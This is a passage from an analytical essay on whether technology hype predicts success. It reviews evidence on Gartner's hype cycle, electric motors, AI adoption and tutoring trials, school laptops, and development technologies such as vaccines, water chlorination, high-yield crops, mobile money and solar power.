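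Linden and Fenn gave durations, but they allowed for so many exceptions that almost any outcome would fit. Suppose a new kind of battery first attracts attention in 2010. It is a "fast-track" technology if most of its intended customers have adopted it by 2013, normal if that takes until 2017, and a "long fuse" technology if it takes until 2028. It is a "phoenix" if enthusiasm for it keeps returning and fading, a "ghost" if it works but nobody wants it, and "extinct" if a rival replaces it first.

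The curve also measures different things at different points. Gartner's analysts agreed on each position among themselves, relying mainly on publicity in the early stages and more on performance and adoption later. The final rise can therefore reflect better performance and wider adoption, even if the press never becomes enthusiastic about the technology again.

### Three checks of the curve

In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany looked for a study of how Gartner's past charts had turned out, found none, and did one himself. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) appeared first on LinkedIn and then in Machine Learning Times. Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, Mullany found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that had then moved through the stages roughly as predicted. More than 50 appeared in only one year. Mullany concluded, in a passage that Gerard quotes,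 that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found patterns that did not match Gartner's reports. They thought peaks and disappointments were still worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that reach the despondency stage, six in ten do not recover.

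Together these estimates imply that out of 100 technologies, about 50 would enter the trough, of which 20 would recover and 30 would not. The other 50 would follow a different course. Cloud computing, solar power and social media, for example, spread without a general slump. Carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home once attracted excitement that has not yet returned.

All three checks used Gartner's charts, which should favour the curve because analysts have to put every technology somewhere on it. But the true share of failures could well be lower than six in ten, because a technology that disappears from the charts may have become part of another product or too ordinary for a list of emerging technologies. Even so, the curve is a poor general rule if most technologies don't follow it.

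The curve may seem convincing because of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. People use the internet every day, so they easily remember that it recovered from the crash of 2000, but hardly anyone thinks about a product that vanished that year. Suppose 20 of 50 technologies recovered from the trough, and someone remembers 18 of those but only 3 of the other 30. Of the 21 cases they remember, 86 per cent recovered, compared with 40 per cent of all 50.

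A slump is weak evidence that a technology will succeed later, because most technologies that enter one never recover. The hype cycle is therefore a bad argument for patience with a failing product. Gerard complains that supporters of blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, used it this way, treating each slump as a sign that success was coming.

### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

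A technology can also disappoint for years because people have not yet reorganised their work around it. The economist Paul David made electric motors, discussed in an earlier section, the standard example of this delay. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for about three decades before the end of the First World War, American manufacturers' output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital they used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, or 76 per cent over the decade.

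In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The building had to be strong enough to hold all this up. When owners first bought electric motors, they often kept the layout and had each motor turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. They saved some energy, but the work hardly changed.

The bigger gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, so materials moved through faster and with less doubling back. They could also change one department without stopping the whole factory. Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electric motors in factories to about 45 years before 1929.

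Many owners had good reason to wait. Suppose a new electric factory costs 500,000 dollars, borrowed at 8 per cent, and saves 30,000 dollars a year in running costs. The interest is 40,000 a year, so an owner whose steam factory still works would lose money by switching. But when the steam factory wears out, building another like it would cost 400,000 dollars. The electric one is then the better choice, because it costs only 100,000 more, and the interest on that is 8,000 a year, well below the 30,000 it saves. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that some owners may also have struggled to imagine a factory in which everything had to change.

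The surge had other causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and had more reason to use workers' time well. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other. Separating their effects would require records from individual factories, which are scarce because the original census returns no longer exist, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains.

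This kind of delay is different from a cycle of hype. Electric motors could have been slow to raise productivity even if nobody had exaggerated their promise. But the example can be misused in the same way as Gartner's curve, because defenders of any disappointing product can say that its users have not reorganised yet. To be convincing, they should name the missing change and point to an organisation that has benefited from making it.

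### How quickly are people adopting AI?

People have taken up generative AI much faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that 45 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT came out. Adoption had reached 20 per cent two years after the internet came on the market, and three years after the personal computer did (Harvard Gazette, 2024). By May 2026, 62 per cent of Americans were using generative AI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*).

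The comparison makes AI's uptake look a little more impressive than it is, because a family in the early 1980s had to spend a large sum on a computer before finding out whether it was useful, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Also, only about a quarter of AI users, or roughly 16 per cent of the population, told pollsters that they used it every day.

Organisations have been slower to adopt AI. Gartner (2026) found that only 17 per cent had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, although more than 60 per cent expected to within two years. It also expects organisations to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. In another Gartner survey, 22 per cent of organisations had successfully expanded their use of AI across several business units or reorganised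 themselves around it.

This resembles the early years of electric motors more closely than the record of individual use does. An insurance company whose staff draft letters with a chatbot, but which still passes each claim through the same six departments, is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts. Unlike a motor, AI might shorten the delay by doing some of the reorganising itself, for example by rewriting the old software that connects those departments.

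Gartner's curve fits AI only loosely, because the technology's position on it seems to depend on whose use one counts. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Gartner had put generative AI in the trough of disillusionment that year. By Linden and Fenn's description, fewer than 5 per cent of the intended users should have adopted a technology at that stage, but nearly half of working-age Americans already had, which seems closer to the plateau. The trough looks more reasonable for companies, since only 5.1 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2024, according to census figures cited by The Economist.

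### A century of machines in schools

New machines have long been promoted in schools as a social remedy. *Teachers and Machines* (1986), by the historian Larry Cuban, traces the use of film, radio and television in American classrooms. In 1922 Thomas Edison predicted that film would largely replace textbooks within a few years. In 1945 William Levenson, who ran the Cleveland schools' radio station, thought that portable radios might become as common in classrooms as blackboards. American Samoa went furthest, rebuilding its school system around televised lessons in 1964, but its schools later reduced television to a supplement.

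Cuban describes a pattern that starts like Gartner's curve. Reformers get excited, and researchers find that pupils can learn as much from the machine as from ordinary teaching. Surveys then show that teachers rarely use it, and reformers blame the teachers. Attention moves on to the next machine, so the pattern has no equivalent of Gartner's "slope of enlightenment".

Cuban thinks the teachers were mostly being sensible. To show a film, a teacher had to find one that suited the lesson, get it in the right week and hope the projector worked. A radio programme went out at a fixed time, whether or not the class had reached that topic. A textbook had none of these problems, and the teacher could stop at any page to help a confused pupil.

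Laptops attracted similar hopes in 2005, when Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched One Laptop per Child. The project designed a cheap, sturdy computer for children in poor countries. It aimed for a price of 100 dollars, but the laptop ended up costing nearly 200. Peru became the project's largest customer, and its government chose at random which of several hundred rural primary schools would receive laptops first.

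Julian Cristia and colleagues reported the early results in *Technology and Child Development* (2012). After about 15 months, the schools with laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others. The children used the laptops a lot, at school and at home, but their maths and language scores were no better, and enrolment had not risen. They did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning.

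*Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), by Santiago Cueto and colleagues, used ten years of official records from 531 schools. The laptops had no significant effect on academic performance, and there was some evidence that pupils moved up through grades more slowly. Pupils who received laptops were no more likely to finish school or go to university. They were better at using computers, but the gain in reasoning found earlier did not appear in this study.

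After ten years, delay is a weak explanation for the trial's result. However, teachers received only limited training, did not improve their own digital skills and seldom used the laptops in class. Peru delivered the laptops without the kind of reorganisation that had made electric motors valuable, so the trial is strong evidence against just handing out laptops but weaker evidence against computers in schools. Toyama's thesis of amplification would also predict this result.

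### Do AI tutors do better?

An AI tutor can explain a mistake and set another problem, which a laptop with general software could not do. The World Bank tested one in Nigeria and reported the results in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues. Secondary school pupils in Benin City stayed after school twice a week for six weeks to practise English with Microsoft's Copilot, while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who had not won a place, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 59 per cent of that group.

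The World Bank equated the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling. This conversion implies that pupils there normally improve by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so the figure partly reflects how little they were learning in ordinary lessons. More importantly, the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from spending more time on English with a teacher in the room. The trial can't show how much.

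A trial in Turkey shows the software's own effect more clearly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and co-authors followed nearly a thousand high school pupils through several maths lessons. Some practised with their books and notes, some with an ordinary version of GPT-4, and some with a version that had teachers' instructions to give hints rather than the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

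During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than pupils with only their books, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the pupils who had never had AI, and the tutoring group scored about the same as those pupils. Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

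Other trials are more encouraging. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. The 194 students learned more in less time with the tutor. The researchers had given it worked solutions and told it to guide students one step at a time. But the trial covered only two lessons, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying alone.

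In a British trial, Google and the maths company Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 pupils, with human tutors checking each message before a pupil saw it. After help from the AI, pupils solved 66.2 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent after help from human tutors alone. Google was testing its own model. The gain was modest, at one more problem solved in every 18, but human tutoring is a much harder standard to beat than no tutoring.

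In the successful programmes, somebody not only provided access to a machine but also chose the lessons, set aside time for them and, in most cases, stopped the software from doing the pupil's thinking. The Turkish trial is the best evidence that this last step matters, because the same model did harm with one set of instructions and no measurable harm with another. It is also a warning that careful design may prevent harm without producing a lasting gain.

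Nobody yet knows whether the gains will last. The AI trials ran for days or weeks, while the Peruvian study followed children for a decade. A fairer test would give one group an AI tutor and another the same number of hours with a teacher or older software, then examine both without AI a year later. In Nigeria, stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones, so a school system that hopes to close gaps should also check which pupils benefit.

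### The sceptics' own failed predictions

Sceptics have been as confidently wrong as enthusiasts. In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked the internet in Newsweek and doubted that people would shop or read newspapers on it. He treated the defects of an early product as permanent. He pointed out that there was no trustworthy way to send money online, which was a real problem in 1995, but companies solved it within a few years. He also objected that the internet had no salespeople, which turned out not to matter much.

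The economist Paul Krugman, who later won a Nobel prize, predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He was more specific than most enthusiasts or sceptics, naming both a date and a standard of comparison, so readers could see that the prediction had failed.

In August 2024, after the seven biggest American technology companies lost 800 billion dollars of market value, Meadway (2024) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Actually That Amazing* that the slump had ended the 18-month boom in AI. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic took in about 27 billion dollars in a single quarter. The boom had not ended in 2024, though investors may still lose their money.

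Linden and Fenn had less excuse to be surprised by AI, since Gartner's business was to spot new technologies, but their judgement in 2003 was reasonable. They called AI "perpetually emerging" and classed it as a phoenix. It had already been through slumps in the 1970s and 1990s, and The Economist notes that research interest was falling again as late as 2020. Until AI's prospects changed quite suddenly, decades of disappointment were a good guide to the following year.

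People remember mistaken dismissals of a technology more than correct ones. Stoll's article is still quoted because it is funny now that online shopping is common, but people rarely quote the columnist who correctly said that most homes would never have a 3D printer. A collection of famous mistakes therefore can't show that sceptics are usually wrong, just as the internet's recovery can't show that hyped technologies usually succeed.

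### What past hype can say about a new technology

The history of other technologies is most useful as a starting estimate. If four in ten technologies recover from the trough, someone who knows nothing else about a technology in a slump should give it a 40 per cent chance of recovery. Specific evidence about the technology should then change that estimate. Suppose technologies that recover are three times as likely as the others to have gained a mass audience before the slump. The odds of recovery for a technology with a mass audience would then rise from 40:60 to 120:60, or two chances in three. Nobody has measured this ratio, but AI's many users and large revenue are better evidence about its future than the shape of Gartner's curve.

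Even a reliable hype cycle would predict only whether people will adopt a technology, not whether it will solve a social problem. Radio and television reached almost every American home within a few decades, but during the same years they failed in schools, often with children who had them at home. AI could likewise become a normal part of office work and still do little for a rural school in Peru.

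## Which technologies have brought broad gains, and why?

Some technologies have clearly improved the lives of poor people, including people in villages with few teachers or doctors. A broad gain here means a large improvement in health or income that researchers have measured and that has reached the poor. An average can't show who benefited. If a new pump earns a village's only landowner 9,000 dollars a year and his nine neighbours nothing, the average household is 900 dollars better off, but nobody poor has gained. The American railways raised national income a great deal, but partly at the expense of Native peoples.

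### Vaccines

Vaccines are the strongest example of a technology that has brought broad gains. In 1974 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme to bring childhood vaccines to every country. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths over the next 50 years, 146 million of them among children under five. Measles vaccine accounted for 61 per cent of the total. Vaccination explained about 40 per cent of the fall in infant mortality worldwide and 52 per cent in WHO's African region.

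Nobody can directly count the deaths that vaccines prevented, so Shattock and colleagues estimated them by combining the results of 22 models. For measles and polio, they simulated how infection would have spread in 194 countries without vaccines. For diseases such as hepatitis B, they took models covering about 110 countries since 2000 and extended them statistically to other countries and earlier years. For tetanus, diphtheria, whooping cough and tuberculosis, they inferred the number of deaths prevented from the number that still occur.

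Suppose 1,000 people a year die of tetanus in a country where 80 per cent of people have had a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of deaths. The vaccine protects 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the population, so the deaths occur among the other 28 per cent. Without it, 1,000 / 0.28 = 3,571 people would die each year, so it saves about 2,570 lives a year. If the vaccine actually prevents only 80 per cent of deaths, it saves about 1,780, so a modest error in its estimated effectiveness changes the result by almost a third.

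Shattock and colleagues gave no margin of error for their total of 154 million because they could not trace the uncertainty through all the models behind it. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens*, an earlier study of 98 poorer countries, put the deaths prevented between 2000 and 2019 at 37 million, with a range of 30 to 48 million. A proportionally similar margin on Shattock's total would be about 125 to 200 million. WHO paid for the larger study and employs several of its authors, but the study left out smallpox eradication and the COVID-19 vaccines, which would have raised the total. Even the lowest of these figures would be a very large gain, and the African and Eastern Mediterranean regions had the largest absolute improvements in survival.

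### Clean water

The evidence on water is less settled. Dirty water spreads diarrhoea, and a small dose of chlorine kills most of the germs. But child deaths are rare enough that a single trial can seldom show whether chlorine prevents them. Kremer, Luby and colleagues therefore pooled 18 randomised trials in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality* (2023). They estimated that treating water reduces the odds of a young child dying by 24 to 27 per cent, at a cost of 28 to 72 dollars for each year of healthy life saved.

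The estimate rests on few deaths. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 15 trials, Kremer and colleagues counted 170 deaths among 11,701 children with treated water and 339 among 13,599 without it. They got much of this information by writing to the researchers who had run the trials, most of whom had set out to study diarrhoea and had never published their figures on deaths.

Sharma Waddington, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water*, relied mostly on published counts of the children who dropped out of each study, which often list deaths. They estimated that treating water at home reduced the odds of death by 7 per cent, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 25 per cent reduction to a 14 per cent increase. The equivalent range for Kremer and colleagues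 is a reduction of 7 to 37 per cent. A reduction of between 7 and 25 per cent would fit both analyses, so they disagree less than their main findings suggest.

Sharma Waddington and colleagues found a larger benefit, 34 per cent lower odds of death, from giving households a better water supply. They think this is because people with plenty of water can wash their hands and food. However, none of the seven water-supply studies was a randomised trial, and four had a high risk of bias.

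The charity evaluator GiveWell uses lower figures than Kremer and colleagues when it decides which programmes to fund. Cohen, one of its researchers, wrote that a reduction of 25 to 30 per cent "felt implausibly high", and that GiveWell assumes 5 to 15 per cent, depending on the country and programme.

Chlorine also helps a child only if someone adds it to the water. In 2022 GiveWell gave $65 million to Evidence Action, a charity that installs chlorine dispensers beside wells and springs in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to release a dose into their container before filling it. Evidence Action's monitoring suggested that five million people in Uganda and Malawi were using the dispensers. Independent surveyors later put the number at less than two million.

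GiveWell found five or six small errors whose effects added up, but no fraud. For example, the charity's own staff tested water for chlorine by comparing the result with a colour wheel, which left room for judgement, and they tended to interview the more enthusiastic households. If a programme reaches two million people instead of five million for the same total cost, the cost per person is two and a half times as high. GiveWell did not renew the grant for the two countries, and Evidence Action announced in *Following the evidence even when it's hard* that it would leave Malawi and cut its Ugandan programme to 55 per cent of its size.

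Historians' estimates of the benefits of clean water have also shrunk. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller compared 13 American cities that began filtering or chlorinating their water in different years. They credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in the cities' death rates in the early twentieth century, and for years other researchers cited this as one of the great successes of public health.

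In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022), Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees went back to the records for 25 cities and found copying errors in the earlier figures for infant deaths. In their results, neither clean water nor the other measures they examined, such as sewage treatment and rules for milk, contributed substantially to the fall in overall mortality. Filtering the water reduced typhoid, but typhoid caused only a small share of deaths. Death rates were already falling for other reasons, and it is hard to separate the effect of a new filtration plant from the effects of better food and housing in the same decade.

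Clean water still saves lives, particularly where children often die of diarrhoea. But the size of the benefit is much less certain than it seemed in 2005, and depends on what else is making people ill.

### High-yield crops

From the 1960s, plant breeders produced varieties of wheat and rice with short, stiff stems that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted them quickly, in what became known as the Green Revolution. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated that high-yield varieties raised harvests per hectare in developing countries by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010.

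To separate the effect of the seeds from everything else that changed in those years, Gollin and colleagues relied on breeders having improved different crops at different times. A country whose soil and climate suit wheat could benefit in the 1960s, while one that depended on a crop the breeders reached later had to wait. They checked whether incomes rose faster in the countries that suited each crop once its new varieties became available. An earlier version of the paper covers ten crops and 84 countries.

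Researchers calculated that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have left income per person in developing countries 17 per cent lower in 2010. The population would have been 223 million larger, since the new crops reduced births by more than they reduced deaths. Without the new varieties, income might have been half as high. Blattman, in *The most important economic event of the past century*, quotes the researchers' caution that this last estimate depends on a "somewhat implausible" alternative. The ten-year delay is the more useful comparison because someone would probably have bred better wheat eventually.

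National income doesn't show whether the poor shared in the gain. Suppose two farmers each sell two tonnes of grain at 200 dollars a tonne. A new seed raises the harvest on the first farmer's irrigated land by 44 per cent, but the second farmer's land is too dry for it. If the larger supply pushes the price down to 160 dollars a tonne, the first farmer's income rises from 400 to about 460 dollars, before he pays for extra fertiliser, while the second's falls to 320. A labourer who used to spend 100 dollars a year on grain saves 20.

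Child deaths are a better guide, and they suggest that poor families did benefit. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (2020), by Jan von der Goltz and colleagues, used records of about 600,000 births in 37 developing countries to estimate that the spread of modern crop varieties reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a starting level of 18 per cent. The estimated effect was stronger in poor households. Neither study subtracts the harm from the polluted rivers and depleted groundwater that heavy use of fertiliser and irrigation has caused in some regions.

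### Mobile money in Kenya

The M-PESA service, which began in 2007, lets Kenyans send money by text message. Customers hand cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits their phone. The recipient can then collect cash from another agent. By the mid-2010s, Kenya had 2,700 cash machines and 110,000 agents, and at least one person in 96 per cent of households used mobile money.

In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), the economists Suri and Jack estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 per cent of the total, out of extreme poverty. They compared households that gained many M-PESA agents within a kilometre of their home between 2008 and 2010 with households in the same area that gained few, looking at how both were living in 2014.

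Households headed by women gained the most. Their rate of extreme poverty was 9 percentage points lower where six agents had opened nearby than where none had. An estimated 185,000 women moved from other work, mainly farming, into business or retail. Relatives could also send help faster after an illness or a bad harvest. The results were mixed for households headed by men.

In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere reject these findings. They object that the study had no control group, that it ignored business failures and rising debt, and that much of M-PESA's profit goes to foreign shareholders. According to a Kenyan survey they cite, about 46 per cent of small businesses close within a year.

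Households with few new agents served as a control group, so the objection about the lack of one is overstated. But the agents' locations were not random. Suri and Jack reported that early agents had not favoured areas that were already richer or growing faster, which makes the comparison more credible but can't rule out every hidden difference. They also lost track of 35 per cent of their households outside Nairobi over six years.

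Bateman and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that new traders may take customers from existing ones. Suppose a woman near an agent opens a stall and earns 100 dollars, all of it from customers who used to buy from a stall two kilometres away. The area is no richer, but the first household has gained 100 dollars and the second has lost 100, so comparing them shows a gap of 200. The study's method could make this gap look like a gain.

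A later randomised trial supports part of the original claim. In *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, Batista and Vicente (2023) found that mobile money made households in rural Mozambican villages better off, especially after floods and other shocks. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion* reports that household spending rose by 35 per cent in the first year and 24 per cent in the second. More people left to work elsewhere and sent money home, while farming in the villages declined.

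Mobile money has not succeeded everywhere as it did in Kenya. *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in other countries as mostly limited. VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023) reports that in Uganda, agents in poor rural areas need extra support before the service changes lives. The Kenyan gain was probably real, but the figure of 194,000 households is uncertain.

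### Solar panels

Solar panels were once so expensive that their main customers were space agencies. Max Roser's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020) puts their inflation-adjusted price at $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. The price has fallen further since.

The price of solar panels has dropped by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. If that total grows a thousandfold, about ten doublings, the price falls to 0.8^10, or 11 per cent, of where it started. But somebody has to buy the expensive early panels for this to happen, and for decades solar power could not compete with coal.

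Governments created most of that early demand. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed people with solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years and added the cost to everyone's bills. Chinese companies then built huge factories to supply the market. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018) that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012. They traced the rest mainly to publicly funded research.

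German customers therefore paid for a large spillover to buyers in poorer countries. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, largely because grid power there was expensive and unreliable. It is less clear that the poor have benefited from this boom, because a family needs savings and its own roof to install panels. As richer customers leave the grid, those who remain must also cover more of its fixed costs.

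Very small solar power systems have reached poorer people. In *A First Step up the Energy Ladder?* (2017), Michael Grimm and colleagues gave randomly chosen households in rural Rwanda solar kits that could run a lamp, a radio and a phone charger. The households spent less on energy and used less kerosene, though these benefits are much smaller than that of surviving measles.

### Electricity connections in rural Kenya

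A full grid connection provides far more power than a solar kit, so it ought to do more for a poor family. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram tested this in 150 communities in western Kenya (*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, 2020). A connection normally cost a household 398 dollars, but they offered it free or at a discount to randomly chosen communities.

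Nearly everyone accepted a free electricity connection, but only about a quarter did so at 171 dollars. People were willing to pay far less than the lines cost to build. Low demand is weak evidence that electricity has little value, since a family without savings or a loan can't pay 171 dollars even for something it badly wants. The results for households that received connections are better evidence. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram found no meaningful improvement in these households' income, health or children's test scores up to 32 months later.

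Families with an electricity connection used very little power, mostly for lights, phones and televisions. Unlike a vaccine, which protects a child without any further purchase, electricity could earn these families money only if they also had customers, a reliable supply, and a sewing machine, welder or fridge.

Electricity can bring larger gains in other conditions. Taryn Dinkelman found in *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (2011) that women's employment rose by about 9 percentage points within five years of electricity reaching communities in rural South Africa. Women there had spent much of the day gathering wood, and many switched to cooking with electricity. The study was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that the Kenyan result depends on which electrical appliances people could afford. Some benefits may also take longer than 32 months to appear, as they did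 in factories that installed electric motors.

### What the successful technologies have in common

| Technology | Does it act directly on the problem? | New habits | Who paid | Who delivered it | How long gains took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Yes | A few clinic visits | Governments and donors | Health services | Decades to reach most children |
| Chlorine dispensers | Yes, if people use them | A dose with every container | Donors | A charity and village volunteers | A few years in trials |
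| High-yield crops | Yes, on harvests | New seed, more fertiliser and water | Foundations, governments, then farmers | Public research centres and seed suppliers | Years to decades |
| Mobile money | Partly, by making help from relatives easier to send | Easy to learn | Users, after a small public grant | A phone company and its agents | About seven years |
| Solar panels | Yes, on energy costs | Few | Governments, electricity customers, then buyers | Private companies | About four decades |
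| Grid connections in rural Kenya | No, they need appliances and customers | New kinds of work | Donors and the state | A public agency | No clear gain after 32 months |

Public or charitable money went into all six cases, including the Kenyan connections, so it can't be what separates the successes from the failure. Governments, foundations or international bodies paid for the research behind the crops, the early market for solar panels and the delivery of vaccines. Even M-PESA began with a grant of a million pounds from the British government, and Bateman and colleagues note that the Kenyan state owns 35 per cent of the company behind it.

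The history of vaccination suggests that low cost alone does not explain why some technologies brought broad gains. In 1980 the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough was decades old and inexpensive. Yet *The World of Immunization* reports that only about 20 per cent of the world's children had received all three doses, and 5 per cent in the poorest countries, so a low price had clearly not been enough to get vaccines to the poor. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, and its partners began a drive to vaccinate every child in 1984, and coverage reached 86 per cent by 2019. Countries also opened more clinics and became richer over those years, which may have contributed to the increase.

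The two explanations are also hard to separate because public institutions often made the technology cheap, most clearly with solar panels. For vaccines, Shattock and colleagues list a fund set up in 1979 that let countries in the Americas buy together at lower prices, and a later commitment by donors to buy pneumonia vaccines in advance. Once a product is cheap, private companies can sometimes spread it without much further help, as they did with solar panels in Pakistan.

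Whether a technology can spread through sales alone depends largely on who receives the benefit. A family that buys a solar panel gets most of the saving, and someone who sends money by phone gets the service they paid for. A measles vaccine also benefits other people's children, because a vaccinated child doesn't infect them. Suppose a dose costs 2 dollars to deliver, a poor family can spare only 1 dollar, and the neighbours gain protection worth 5 dollars. The dose is well worth giving, but no company could sell it to the family at a profit. Somebody else has to pay the difference, so public money matters more for vaccines than for mobile money.

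The comparison also suggests that gains depend on how much the user has to do, and neither money nor a low price can guarantee that this will be little. Vaccines and chlorine are both cheap and act directly on disease, and in poor countries both depend on donors. But WHO's 1984 vaccination schedule took five visits in a child's first nine months, while a mother who fetches water twice a day has to remember to add chlorine 730 times a year. This difference fits Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that a fix should largely work by itself, as does the small effect of laptops in Peruvian schools.

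Engineers can sometimes remove the need for people to make a habit of adding chlorine by fitting an in-line chlorinator to a pipe or tank, which treats the water before anyone collects it. Cohen gives an estimate that such a programme in Malawi reduces child deaths by about 12 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the dispensers in Uganda. The countries differ, so the device may not explain the whole gap. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley — In-Line Chlorination Research* describes a small trial in Nigeria that could lead to one large enough to measure the effect on deaths.

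But mobile money changed people's habits, and it spread faster than any of the others. Kenyans already sent cash to relatives, often by bus or with a friend, and M-PESA made that easier. People seem to take up a new habit readily when it replaces a more troublesome one and the reward is immediate. Chlorinating water, by contrast, adds a few seconds of work and an unpleasant taste, and a mother who skips it will probably never know which glass of water made her child ill.

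### Why these cases are not a fair sample

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and this section covers these six because they are well studied. Economists and doctors are more likely to spend years measuring a technology that seems to have worked, so survivorship bias is a risk here, as it is with the hype cycle. Governments and donors probably also paid for many inventions that disappeared with little notice.

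The choice of cases also favours benefits that are easy to measure. A health ministry can record vaccinations and deaths, and researchers can withhold a free electricity connection from some villages for a few years. Bicycles, refrigerators and ordinary mobile phones may have helped poor people as much as anything in the table, but they spread through millions of separate purchases, and nobody kept a comparison group.

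A fairer test would list the technologies that governments and donors were backing in a given year, before anyone knew the results, and follow all of them for 20 years. It would also need to check whether people were using them. The independent survey of chlorine dispensers cost just over 900,000 dollars, about 1.4 per cent of the grant it examined. Without it, the programme would probably still be counted as a success with five million users.
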